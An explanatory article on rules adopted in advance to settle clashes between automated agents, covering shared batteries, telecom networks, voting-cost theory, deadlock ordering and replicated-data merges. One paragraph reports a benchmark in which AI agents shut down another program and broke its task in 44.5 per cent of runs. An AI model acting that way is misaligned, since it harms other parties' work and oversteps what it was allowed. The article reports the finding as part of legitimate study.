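# Pre-agreed conflict-resolution rules for fast automated decisions

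## What is a pre-agreed conflict-resolution rule?

A pre-agreed conflict-resolution rule is a rule that several parties adopt in advance to settle which of their decisions takes effect, or how to combine them, when the decisions clash. Familiar examples are right of way at a road junction and the casting vote of a committee's chair. Such rules matter for automated systems because programs that share equipment, accounts or markets can make incompatible decisions faster than a person could read them. The alternative is to seek agreement each time a clash occurs.

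Battery control on an electricity network illustrates the difference. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network on which two software agents (programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf) share control of a pair of batteries. The first agent is meant to keep the cost of power down, and the second to hold reserves for an outage. In the nineteenth hour of the simulated day, when grid power costs more than average, the first proposes to discharge the batteries at about 0.34 megawatts, and the second proposes to charge them at the same rate. The simulation works hour by hour. To add time pressure, suppose instead that a single battery needs its setting within five seconds.

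### The basic terms

Two or more decisions conflict when the parties cannot carry them all out, or when the decisions defeat each other's purpose. Sharing the battery is not in itself a conflict. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents behave when another program already holds a resource they need, separates sharing from conflict by capacity. If a resource has capacity $C_R$, a running task occupies $C_A$ and a new task needs $C_B$, the two tasks conflict when $C_A + C_B > C_R$, or when sharing slows the new task below what it requires. For resources with no meaningful capacity, such as a lock on a file, the test is whether the two claims can coexist. The battery falls under this second test because it cannot charge and discharge at once. *ClashBench* also checks that the running task causes the conflict. The new task must succeed when the resource is free, fail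 or fall short while the first task holds it, and succeed again once the first task releases it.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) defines a conflict as a situation in which agents, given their beliefs, can find no course of action that serves the goals better than every alternative. Some of these conflicts disappear once the agents share what they know. The battery conflict would remain, because a low bill and a full reserve call for opposite settings that evening.

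The decision window is the time between noticing a conflict and the moment when nobody can change the outcome. For the battery, it closes when the setting is due. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, uses a related idea, the "reversibility window", which is the time within which someone can still undo an action without mounting cost. That window may stay open after the command has gone out, so a system whose actions are easy to correct can use a cruder rule.

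The agents' owners can prepare for the clash through pre-commitment, which means binding themselves to a rule before they know which conflicts will arise and whom the rule will favour. The owner of the cost agent might accept in January that reserves come first whenever the battery is less than half full, without knowing how many expensive evenings that will mean. With ad hoc consensus, the agents instead look for an agreement after the clash has appeared, and nobody has decided what happens if they fail. If the five seconds run out, the result depends on how the system happens to be built. The last command to reach the battery might stand, or the battery might go on doing whatever it did before.

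Such accidents tend to favour the party with the power to push the other aside. Xie and colleagues let agents shut down a program that was in their way but didn't tell them whose task came first. Across 17 models, the agents completed their own task and broke the other program's in 44.5 per cent of runs. Every test case was designed to contain a conflict, so this figure doesn't show how often agents do damage in ordinary use. It does suggest that programs without a rule will often go ahead with their own task rather than wait for one.

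A fallback is the outcome that takes effect if the parties do not agree in time, so that this outcome is chosen deliberately rather than left to accident. Escalation passes the conflict to a person or body with more authority, here perhaps an operator in the utility's control room. Residual authority is the right to decide whatever the agreed rules do not cover. If the battery overheats and both proposals become dangerous, a rule about cost and reserves does not help, and somebody needs the authority to say so. Someone must hold that right beforehand, because otherwise there is nobody to escalate the conflict to.

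### The parts of a complete rule

"Reserves before cost" is a precedence, a fixed order of who prevails over whom, but not a complete rule. It does not specify when it applies, what happens if the battery's charge reading is missing, or whether the owners can change it halfway through an evening. A complete rule has five parts. The table compares an invented rule for the battery with Besanson's worked example, in which an AI agent places purchase orders for a company.

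| Part | Battery (invented) | Purchase orders (Besanson) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The two proposed settings differ | The agent is about to place an order of €50,000 or more |
| Selection | Reserves prevail below half charge, cost above it | A purchasing manager approves, refuses or changes the order |
| Fallback | No charge reading within three seconds: the battery idles | No answer within 600 seconds: refusal |
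| Override | The control-room operator may set the battery by hand | The manager's ruling stands, but a changed order goes through the checks again |
| Change | Both owners sign, and the change starts the following month | Each threshold has an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history |

Besanson requires every rule to state its source, its class, the condition that triggers it, the point at which the system checks that condition, the response, and how sensitive the check should be. A rule that lacks any of these, he writes, "is not a constraint; it is a comment." His evidence is a synthetic purchasing task in a single-author working paper, so the list is best read as a sensible specification that still needs a trial in a real company.

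The trigger in his example is deliberately based on two plain facts, the kind of action and the amount of money. Using a second language model to judge whether an order looks acceptable would add delay and reintroduce the unpredictability the rule is meant to contain.

A conflict-resolution rule can select a compromise between competing actions. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a mobile network where one program proposes switching off a radio carrier to save energy while another predicts more traffic. The paper's proposed rule ranks service above energy saving, so the carrier stays on, but at reduced power to save some energy.

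The right fallback depends on whether doing nothing is safe. Besanson's fallback is refusal, which works for purchase orders because an unplaced order can usually wait. In Belter and Głąbowski's design for networks, which nobody has yet tested, the higher-priority action goes ahead and the lower-priority one fails if no resolution arrives in time. A battery left idle for an hour saves no money and builds no reserve, but this does little harm, whereas a network that ignored a surge in traffic would drop its users.

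Whether the rule binds anyone depends on the procedure for changing it. If the cost agent's owner could lower the half-charge threshold at seven in the evening, when power was expensive and the battery was at 45 per cent, the January agreement would be useless. Rules also become outdated. Besanson gives the example of a condition written for a 2024 reading of a European law, which keeps producing records that show no problem after the courts have changed their reading.

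### Votes and negotiations

A voting procedure can be a pre-agreed rule even though the outcome depends on what the voters think at the time. Suppose five agents have a claim on the battery and their owners agree in advance to go by majority. The threshold of three votes in five is a pre-agreed rule, and so would be a requirement of unanimity. Neither guarantees a result, because votes may arrive late, three options may split the votes two, two and one, and a single holdout can block unanimity. The owners can solve this for majority voting by adding that the battery idles unless some option has three votes after three seconds.

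For fast decisions, a pre-agreed rule must guarantee an outcome within the decision window, however much discussion it allows. Belter and Głąbowski let network controllers negotiate for a limited period when there is time, and have a supervising layer decide alone when there is not. One procedure that Poudel and colleagues tried gives the agents ten rounds to negotiate, then uses a weighted average of their proposals as the setting, whether or not they agree. Both are pre-agreed rules that include negotiation. A company with a long-standing written policy of "deciding by consensus", but no deadline or default, is still practising ad hoc consensus.

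An outcome on time may of course be a bad one.

### Five types of conflict

Which rule will work depends on the type of conflict. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) sorts conflicts between agents that run telecommunications networks into five types. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted by individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 12 December. Two of its four authors work for Huawei, which makes network equipment, one for the University of Oulu and one for Viavi Solutions.

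According to Janz and colleagues, two agents with different views of the network conflict only when the difference leads them to take actions that work against each other.

In a hard contradiction, no plan can satisfy both instructions. For example, one instruction caps a radio cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second while another requires more than 8 on the same cell. The remedy is to refuse one of them, send it back to its owner, or apply a priority.

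According to the draft, soft contradictions are the most common type in operation. The demands conflict without being strictly incompatible, as when one instruction sets a minimum bandwidth and another sets a maximum cost. People usually can't tell in advance whether both limits can be met, so the remedy is a compromise reached by bargaining, pricing or weighing the two aims.

An ordering conflict occurs when two agents act on the same equipment and the result depends on which acts first. If one program turns a radio carrier off and another turns it on, the later command determines whether the carrier is on or off, unless something controls the sequence.

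Impact-level conflicts are the hardest. The two agents act on different equipment, but one action undoes the effect of the other. For instance, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the gain.

In the last type, an agent's action conflicts with a standing constraint, such as a configuration that an engineer entered by hand. There is no other party to bargain with, so either the system follows a precedence rule, or someone restates the old setting as a goal that the system can weigh against the agent's goal.

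Whether the battery conflict is hard or soft depends on how one describes it. The commands to charge and discharge are a hard contradiction, but the aims of low cost and ample reserves are a soft one. Since the battery's setting can take any value between the two proposals, a compromise is possible, but a rule-maker who writes down only the commands rules it out.

Janz and colleagues think the five types matter less than whether a conflict is visible or emergent. A visible conflict can be found by inspecting the agents' goals and plans, while an emergent one appears only when the system tries to carry everything out together. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), the slides that accompany the draft, classes hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with standing constraints as mostly visible, and soft and impact-level conflicts as mostly emergent.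 A checker that compares plans before the agents act can catch the visible conflicts. Emergent conflicts call for trial runs beforehand, for example on a simulated copy of the network, and for assessment afterwards.

The draft's worked example concerns a "slice", a share of network capacity set aside for one kind of service. An operator enlarges one slice, and within a fraction of a second the radio program takes capacity from a neighbouring slice to make room. The admission program is already letting in users up to the new quota, but the routing program's new paths take seconds to minutes to settle. In the meantime, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target. Each program has worked correctly, and checking every request would reveal no error, because the problem lies in the timing. The draft asserts that such cases dominate live operation but gives no count of incidents, so this is a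 judgement by people who know the field. However common these cases are, a rule triggered by comparing plans cannot catch them, because the conflict does not appear in any of the plans.

### How long the parties have

Little of a decision window is available for settling the conflict. Belter and Głąbowski write the constraint for network control as

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \leq T_{\text{control}},$$

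where $T_{\text{control}}$ is the whole time allowed, $T_{\text{decision}}$ the time the programs take to form their proposals, $T_{\text{enforcement}}$ the time to put the result into effect, and $T_{\text{assurance}}$ whatever remains for checking the proposals and resolving a clash. If the two battery agents need one second to compute their proposals and the command needs another to reach the battery, three of the five seconds are left.

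The shortest windows for a decision are in finance. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) describes a race that begins when public news makes a posted price out of date. Rival firms rush to trade at the old price while the firm that posted it rushes to withdraw it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, studies these races using exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data omit, so it can identify the losers of each race as well as the winner. The data come from the London Stock Exchange and cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Races most commonly last five to ten millionths of a second, and a share in the FTSE 100 index sees about one a minute. That leaves no time for discussion,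 so electronic exchanges handle each order as it arrives, under what *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls price-time priority, in which the best price goes first and, among equal prices, the earliest order.

| Setting | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share trading, London | 5–10 millionths of a second | Most common length of a race (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill) |
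| Mobile network, fast control | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Timescale of the control loop (Belter and Głąbowski) |
| Mobile network, slower control | 1 second or longer | Timescale of the control loop (Belter and Głąbowski) |
| Language-model agent | Tens of seconds | One call to a strong model, by the author's estimate (Besanson) |
| Power-grid batteries | 1 hour | Interval between settings in a simulation (Poudel and colleagues) |

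The language-model row shows how long an agent takes to respond, but the time available depends on what the agent controls. Besanson puts a simple rule check in ordinary code at microseconds to a few milliseconds, so the half-charge rule could run hundreds of times in the battery's three seconds. A single call to the model might not finish in that time. With an hour between settings, the two agents would have time to negotiate. At twenty seconds a call and one call per agent per round, five rounds of offers would take them 200 seconds.

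## When does agreeing in advance beat deciding case by case?

With an hour between settings, the two battery agents could settle every clash by negotiation. Their owners may still prefer a rule, because each negotiation uses resources and another clash may arise the next evening. The best-known analysis of this choice comes from the economics of politics. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group before knowing what the group will vote on.

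### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

Such a person weighs two costs. External costs are the harm the person expects from decisions that others take against his or her interests. Decision-making costs are the time and effort the person expects to spend on reaching agreement. Both depend on how many members must agree before the group acts. If the group has $N$ members and $N_a$ of them must agree, member $i$ prefers the value of $N_a$ that minimises

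$$C_i(N_a) + D_i(N_a),$$

where $C_i$ is the external cost and $D_i$ the decision-making cost. $C_i$ falls as $N_a$ rises, and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because a member with a veto will block anything harmful. $D_i$ rises with $N_a$, slowly at first and then steeply.

The steep part comes from holdouts. If three votes out of five are enough, the others can replace a member who asks too much, so members gain little by being stubborn. If all five must agree, nobody can be replaced, so each member can demand most of the benefit in exchange for their vote. Buchanan and Tullock think that under unanimity the costs might approach infinity in a large group, if we include the bargains that never get made.

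The table applies the method to a group of five, with invented figures.

| Votes needed | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total | Total if external costs are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 605 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | **45** | 315 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 | **140** |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Requiring three votes works best for ordinary decisions, and requiring four works best for dangerous ones. A group therefore benefits from having several rules, with stricter ones for decisions that can seriously harm a member. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block a change in how a plot may be used. Their argument does not favour a bare majority as such, and a bare majority comes out best in the fourth column only because of the figures chosen.

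The top row of the table, where any one member can act for everybody, describes many automated systems that have no pre-agreed rule. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town in which any resident may order road repairs at public expense. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a better street against a small share of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. Equipment that obeys whichever agent sent the latest command has the same problem. Putting one commissioner in charge of the roads would cost the average taxpayer less, since only one person could spend everyone's money. Similar reasoning favours naming one controller over obeying the latest command on a network with dozens of agents.

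If reaching agreement took no time or effort, every member would insist on a veto. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the book, illustrates this with several drillers who share an underground pool of oil. A driller with modern equipment suffers from the others' unrestrained pumping, so he supports limits set by majority vote. He may then vote against the limit the majority chooses, because a different one would suit his equipment better. He accepts the arrangement only because he expects to lose less from being outvoted than from seeking everyone's consent to each limit. All the drillers can reason this way, so they may agree unanimously to a rule under which each will sometimes lose.

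Much of the effort that a rule saves would have been wasted. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe two people who could both gain by exchanging apples for coconuts. Many rates of exchange would leave both better off, so each hides how much he wants the trade in the hope of a better rate. The haggling moves the gain from one to the other without adding to it. If they had agreed some other way, they could have divided what the haggling used up. Buchanan and Tullock still expect rational bargainers to reach an efficient deal ultimately, and cite laboratory experiments on two-person bargaining. But such a deal is of little use to the battery's owners if they reach it after the setting is due.

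Majority voting would not help those owners either. In a group of two, a majority is both members, so each agent keeps its veto. The owners need another way to break ties, such as an order of precedence, a formula for averaging the proposals or a third party who decides. Letting one party decide everything removes the bargaining, as Buchanan and Tullock note, but exposes everyone else to that party's choices.

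Their evidence that agreement gets harder as more people must consent is everyday experience of committees, and the burden they consider is people's time and effort. Bargaining between software agents mainly uses computing and causes delay. Concealment also matters less if one company owns both agents, because it can have them exchange their true figures, and one agent's loss may be the other's gain in the same accounts. The argument that bargaining is burdensome therefore applies best to agents with rival owners, while a single owner has to worry mainly about delay.

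### Not knowing whom the rule will favour

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people are also more likely to agree on a rule than on an outcome, because they cannot predict which side they will be on when the rule applies. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others, in no particular pattern, does best with a rule that suits the average participant. Choosing a rule is like discussing the rules of a game before it starts. People may still disagree about how a rule would work, but argument can settle that more easily than a clash of interests.

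A right-of-way rule at a road junction is a good example. A driver who must give way to traffic from the right will approach from the right about as often as from the left, so they have no reason to want the opposite rule.

The battery example fits the argument badly. Under the rule "reserves before cost below half charge", the owner of the cost agent knows in January that their agent will lose every time the battery runs low, though not how often that will happen or how much it will cost. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to societies where people can foresee permanent coalitions and one of these has a clear advantage from the start. Automated agents' alliances are unusually easy to foresee because the agents often have fixed jobs. A program built to save energy will favor saving energy in every conflict. This seems the most serious limit on applying the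 argument to software.

Owners can restore some of the uncertainty by agreeing on a broader rule. If the rule covers many kinds of equipment for several years and gives priority to the agent whose delay would do more damage, each owner can expect to win some of the time. But someone must then estimate the damage in each conflict, which takes time and invites exaggeration.

The owners can also agree when they know whom the rule favours, if one pays the other for consent. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a factory's smoke damages nearby property. If stopping the smoke is worth more to the neighbours than it costs the factory, a tax on the neighbours can pay for the equipment that removes it, and everyone can accept the arrangement. Similarly, the owner of the reserve agent could pay the owner of the cost agent a yearly fee for precedence. They would bargain over the fee once a year instead of bargaining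 every evening.

People need a procedure for agreeing on a rule, and someone must have chosen that procedure too. Buchanan and Tullock don't pursue this regress and assume that everyone must consent to the rules. That assumption largely keeps out biased rules, since nobody can adopt one unless the people it harms accept it. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of a later book by Brennan and Buchanan, accepts that uncertainty makes it considerably easier to agree on rules but leaves open whether it makes unanimity a reasonable requirement. In automated systems, the company that runs the platform may write the rule itself. Its belief that every owner would have agreed is a guess about their interests. Owners have consented only if they saw the rule and were free to refuse it.

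### Cases that recur

Lawyers face a similar choice when they decide how precise to make a law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the cost of working out what a law requires before people act with the cost of doing so afterwards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature has already decided how fast is too fast. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides what was reasonable after the driver has acted.

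A rule usually takes more effort to create than a standard. A standard usually takes more effort to use, because people must figure out what it requires of them and courts must figure it out again for each case. The better choice therefore depends on how often the conflict comes up. A legislature sets a rule's content once, however many cases follow, while a standard requires extra effort in every case. For a kind of conflict that will happen only twice, deciding each case as it arises takes less effort.

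A standard differs from ad hoc consensus because a court can impose a decision under a standard, whereas two agents seeking consensus may never reach one. The same reasoning about timing still applies, and the lack of a judge strengthens the case for agreeing in advance, because agents that wait may not decide at all.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a rule, because they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A rule can therefore prevent some conflicts over the battery. An agent that can check in advance that reserves prevail below half charge has no reason to propose a discharge at 45 per cent.

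### A worked example

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that the two owners spend €100,000 on agreeing a rule, including the time of lawyers and engineers. The rule is somewhat crude, so each time it applies it gives a result €50 worse than the best available. Without a rule, deciding a conflict costs €500, including the cost of delay. After $n$ conflicts, the rule is cheaper if

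$$100{,}000 + 50n < 500n.$$

The rule saves €450 per conflict, so it recovers its fixed cost of €100,000 at the 223rd conflict (€100,000 / €450 = 222.2). By then, the rule has cost €111,150 in total, compared with €111,500 for deciding case by case.

The owners recover their money after 223 conflicts, so the time it takes depends on how often the agents clash. At one conflict a day, it takes under eight months, and at one a month, more than 18 years. At one a minute, which is about how often Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found races in a FTSE 100 share, it takes less than four hours.

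The result depends on the ratio of the one-off cost to the saving per conflict. If better software cut the cost of deciding a case to €250, the saving would fall to €200 and the rule would save money overall only from the 501st conflict. Cheaper negotiation therefore weakens the case for a rule, provided it is also fast enough.

The owners can also choose how detailed to make the rule. Kaplow separates this choice from whether to decide beforehand or afterwards, because both rules and standards can be simple or complex. If another €40,000 of engineering cut the loss from poor fit by €40 a conflict, from €50 to €10, the added detail would pay for itself after 1,000 conflicts.

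So far the rule has met only the conflicts it was written for. Suppose now that a share $p$ of conflicts is of a kind nobody foresaw, and that the rule handles each of these so badly that it costs a further €100,000. A rule for cost and reserves might, for example, keep charging a battery that is overheating. The average cost of a conflict under the rule rises from €50 to €50 plus €100,000 times $p$, and the rule pays once

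$$n > \frac{100{,}000}{450 - 100{,}000\,p}.$$

| Share of conflicts unforeseen | The rule pays, on average, from conflict number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 223 |
| 0.1% | 286 |
| 0.2% | 401 |
| 0.3% | 667 |
| 0.4% | 2,001 |
| 0.45% or more | never |

If surprises occur in 0.45 per cent of conflicts, or about one in 222, the expected loss from them is €450 per conflict, which cancels the whole saving. Above that rate, each further conflict makes the rule more expensive on average than deciding case by case, so the rule would lose money even if the agreement had cost nothing.

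This second result depends mainly on how much the owners lose when the rule fails. If an operator can override the rule early enough to limit the loss to €10,000, the owners can tolerate surprises in up to 4.5 per cent of conflicts, ten times as many as before. Spending on the override may then do more good than trying to foresee a few more cases.

The example favours case-by-case decisions in one respect, because it assumes they would catch every surprise at the usual cost of €500. In practice, operators and software miss some surprises. If they avoided the extra loss only half the time, the rule's average disadvantage in a surprise would halve and the limit would double to 0.9 per cent. The owners could also amend the rule after a bad evening, so that the same surprise doesn't cost them twice. However, the example also assumes that both owners follow the rule when it goes against them,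 and they will be tempted to break it.

A limit as low as 0.45 per cent is difficult to check. To be 95 per cent confident that surprises are rarer than that, the owners would need about 665 conflicts in a row without one, assuming surprises occur independently and at a constant rate. They could collect this evidence before adopting the rule by deciding each case as usual and recording what the rule would have done. But a change in the equipment or the market could make the record useless. Any rule the owners write will also leave some eventualities uncovered, making it what economists call an incomplete contract.

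### When discussion cannot finish in time

All of this assumes that the parties can decide case by case if they are willing to spend the time and effort. They cannot when the decision is due before a discussion could end. Unless someone can halt the action, the alternative to a rule is then whatever would happen by accident.

*The Costs of Decision-Making* describes a slower version of this problem. People harmed by a private activity could in principle negotiate an end to it, but the harm continues if getting everyone to agree takes too much time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock are writing about large groups, but a short enough window also prevents two parties from reaching an agreement, however much they would pay for more time.

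This strengthens the case for rules. Suppose the accidental outcome costs €2,000 on average, while the rule still costs €50 in poor fit. The rule then saves €1,950 per conflict and pays from the 52nd conflict. Surprises also matter less. The extra loss of €100,000 assumed that, without the rule, people or agents would have had time to notice that something was wrong. If nobody has that time, the accidental outcome may be just as bad. A crude rule is therefore easier to defend when there are five seconds to decide than when there is an hour.

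Accidental outcomes are not always costly, though. A battery that reliably follows the latest command already has a rule in effect, even if nobody chose it. If that rule costs the owners €40 per conflict, a new one that costs €50 per conflict will never save them money.

If the system can wait safely, as the battery can, halting the action gives the parties time to discuss the conflict. They still have to agree in advance on who or what may stop the system, what signal will stop it, and what state it should wait in, but that is less to settle than a full rule. Stock exchanges make this kind of preparation for trading halts.

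One objection to this argument is that speed is often a choice. The battery's owners chose to allow five seconds instead of an hour, and a company that speeds up its own system is responsible for having no time to consult anyone. This is a good objection where one owner controls the pace. In those cases, slowing down should be compared with both agreeing on a rule in advance and leaving the outcome to accident.

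Slowing down can be expensive, however, because it delays every decision, not just those that conflict. If one decision in 1,000 leads to a conflict and the slower pace costs €2 per decision, the owners pay €2,000 per conflict before any discussion begins. Pausing only when two proposals clash avoids most of that cost, but it works only for conflicts the system can detect beforehand, which excludes emergent ones.

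The objection is weaker where rivals set the pace for one another. A trading firm that pauses for a second to think will lose the chance to trade at an out-of-date price to a firm that doesn't. All the firms might prefer a slower market, but none can create one by slowing down alone. They need a common speed limit, either agreed in advance or imposed by the exchange. Getting everyone's consent would be hard for the reasons Buchanan and Tullock give. The fastest firm knows before the discussion starts that it would lose the most from a speed limit, so it has a strong reason to hold out.

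## How can a rule settle a conflict without any discussion?

Programs that share a computer had to settle conflicts long before anyone built AI agents. Two programs may need the same printer or try to change the same record, and discussing every clash would take longer than the work itself. Computer scientists therefore looked for rules that each program can follow on its own, and tried to prove what those rules guarantee. In exchange for these guarantees, a program may have to wait longer, lose a change, or be refused a request that the system could have met.

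### Taking things in a fixed order

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated one such conflict in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and eating the spaghetti takes two forks, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. The forks stand for anything that only one program can use at once, such as a printer or a file.

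Five philosophers sit around a table with forks numbered 1 to 5 between them. The first sits between forks 1 and 2, the second between forks 2 and 3, and so on to the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1. Each philosopher picks up the left fork, waits for the right one, eats, and then puts both down. If all five get hungry at once, the first takes fork 1 and waits for fork 2, which the second is holding, and so on round to the fifth, who takes fork 5 and waits for fork 1. Nobody puts down a fork before eating, so nobody ever eats. This is a deadlock, a state in which each party waits for another and none can proceed.

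In *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, Dijkstra's remedy is to number the forks and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four of the philosophers carry on as before, but the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, must now start with fork 1.

To see why this rules out deadlock, imagine a circle of philosophers who are all waiting for one another. One of them is waiting for fork $p$. Whoever holds $p$ is also waiting, for some fork $q$, and because everyone picks up forks in rising order, $q$ must be higher than $p$. The holder of $q$ is waiting for a still higher fork $r$. Following the circle back to its start gives

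$$p < q < r < \dots < p,$$

which is impossible, so no such circle can exist.

The proof works for any number of programs and any numbering, and the programs don't have to exchange any messages. Every philosopher eventually eats if two further conditions hold. First, every meal must end, because a philosopher who dies holding a fork blocks the neighbour under any rule. Second, no philosopher waiting for a fork may be passed over forever.

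The rule can still make people wait longer than necessary. Suppose all five philosophers get hungry at once and a meal takes ten minutes. The first four pick up forks 1 to 4, while the fifth waits for fork 1 with empty hands. The fourth takes fork 5 and eats, which frees fork 4 for the third, and so on. They eat one at a time, so the meals take 50 minutes in total and the fifth philosopher waits for 40. Two philosophers who are not neighbours can eat together, so a planner who could see the whole table could have fed everyone in 30 minutes.

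Dijkstra called his own numbering trick "ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary. He accepted it only where programs hold shared resources so briefly that waits are rare and very short. *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* contrasts this with a printer in a busy office, which should be in use nearly all the time and where it matters who goes next.

*Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* also offers a fairer method. A philosopher who becomes hungry gives way to any neighbour who is already hungry or eating, so neighbours eat in the order in which they became hungry. But this works only if no two neighbours declare their hunger at the same instant, and preventing that is a smaller version of the original problem. Dijkstra suggests that the numbering might settle the order of the declarations, which are brief, while the long meals remain first come, first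 served.

A rule can settle a conflict without discussion only if the parties differ in some way. Chandy and Misra observe that when programs conflict, one of them has to win, so it must have a property that the others lack. For the rule to be fair, that property must not always belong to the same program. Two aircraft on a collision course must also differ in some way, since otherwise both might climb.

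Fixed ordering is in everyday use. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) describes a database that locks records before changing them and requests locks across all servers in a single order to avoid deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests related rules on language models.

An ordering rule settles who goes first, but it doesn't ensure that the parties' actions make sense together. Suppose the cost agent and the reserve agent each need both batteries. A rule that agents must claim battery A before battery B prevents them from taking one each and waiting forever for the other. But the cost agent may then discharge both batteries and release them, after which the reserve agent charges them again, adding wear to the owners' batteries for no benefit.

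### Merging separate copies

Sometimes each party can change its own copy of the data without waiting for the others, and the system combines the copies later. Two people can edit a shared shopping list this way on phones without a signal. In *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) identified conditions that guarantee the copies will end up the same. In one version of their method, each copy accepts changes immediately and from time to time sends its whole state to another copy, which merges that state into its own.

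The network may deliver these states late, in different orders or more than once. The merge, written $x \sqcup y$ for states $x$ and $y$, needs three properties to handle this.

| Property | Formula | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative | $x \sqcup y = y \sqcup x$ | Two copies merge the same states in different orders and disagree |
| Associative | $(x \sqcup y) \sqcup z = x \sqcup (y \sqcup z)$ | One copy receives $y$ and $z$ separately, another receives them already merged, and the two disagree |
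| Idempotent | $x \sqcup x = x$ | The same state arrives twice and counts twice |

Taking the larger of two numbers has all three properties, so copies that record the day's highest temperature are easy to merge. Addition lacks the third. Suppose one control room has counted three alarms and another has counted two. If the first room merges by adding, it gets five, which is correct. But if the second room's message arrives again, the first room adds two again and gets seven.

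The solution is to keep a separate tally for each room, which only that room may raise. Merging two records takes the larger figure for each room. The first room's record is then (3, 0) and the second room's is (0, 2). They merge to (3, 2), a total of five, and merging the second record again changes nothing. With a second set of tallies for subtractions, the same method can track an account balance.

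Shapiro and colleagues also require that an update never move a state backwards in the ordering the merge uses. The tallies meet this condition because they never fall. If every change also eventually reaches every working copy, any two copies that have received the same changes will hold the same state. The copies need no vote or central controller, and the method still works if all but one of them crash.

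This guarantees that the copies agree, but the result they agree on may be wrong. Many databases use a simpler merge called "last write wins", which stamps each change with the time and keeps the latest. As long as every copy breaks ties the same way, this merge always converges, because taking the later of two times is another case of taking the larger number.

Suppose a bank keeps two copies of an account that holds 100. One copy records a withdrawal of 30 and writes the new balance, 70. A second later the other copy, which hasn't yet received that update, records a withdrawal of 20 and writes 80. Both copies end up at 80, although the account should hold 50. The first withdrawal has disappeared, and neither the customer nor the bank receives an error message. Bailis and colleagues call this a classic example of a "lost update".

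Last write wins does little harm when only the newest value matters, as with the current reading of a thermometer. But when the conflict is between decisions that people made for a reason, it throws one party's decision away. It also depends on the machines' clocks agreeing. If one machine's clock runs a minute fast, its change will override any change that another machine makes during the following minute.

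### Which conditions survive a merge

Tallies would have recorded both withdrawals, but they can't prevent an overdraft. Suppose the account again holds 100, the link between two branches is down, and a customer asks for 70 at each. Each branch sees a balance of 100 and pays. When the link returns, the merge gives

$$100 - 70 - 70 = -40.$$

The copies agree, but the account is overdrawn. A last-write-wins rule would also have hidden the problem, by showing a balance of 30 after the bank had paid out 140.

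The requirement that the balance not fall below zero is an invariant, a condition that must always be true. Shapiro and colleagues define a conflict as simultaneous updates that may each be correct alone but together break an invariant, as the two withdrawals do.

Bailis and colleagues asked which invariants a system can protect without coordination, that is, without making one operation wait for news of another. Suppose two copies start from the same state and separately reach the states $D_i$ and $D_j$, both of which satisfy the invariant $I$. The operations are "invariant confluent" if the merged state $D_i \sqcup D_j$ also satisfies $I$, for every such pair that the operations can produce. A system can then do four things together if, and only if, its operations have this property:

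- keep the invariant true in every copy;
- respond to every request, refusing one only if it would break the invariant in the copy that receives it;
- bring all copies to the same state eventually;
- carry out each operation without waiting for the others.

One half of the proof is easy, because if any two valid states merge into a valid state, each copy can check its own changes and merge without risk. The other half involves a branch that has lost its link and receives a request for 70. It can't tell whether the other branch has already paid out 70 or nothing. If it pays, the account may be overdrawn, and if it refuses or waits, it gives up the prompt response or the freedom from coordination. A better program wouldn't help, because the information it needs is on the other side of the broken link.

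Whether an invariant is safe depends on the operation as well as on the invariant, as these results from Bailis and colleagues show.

| Invariant | Safe without coordination | Needs coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A total stays above a floor | Raising it | Lowering it |
| A total stays below a ceiling | Lowering it | Raising it |
| Every identity number is unique | Asking for any unused number | Asking for a particular number |
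| Every employee belongs to an existing department | Adding an employee | Deleting a department but keeping its staff records |
| At least one user remains | Adding a user | Removing users |

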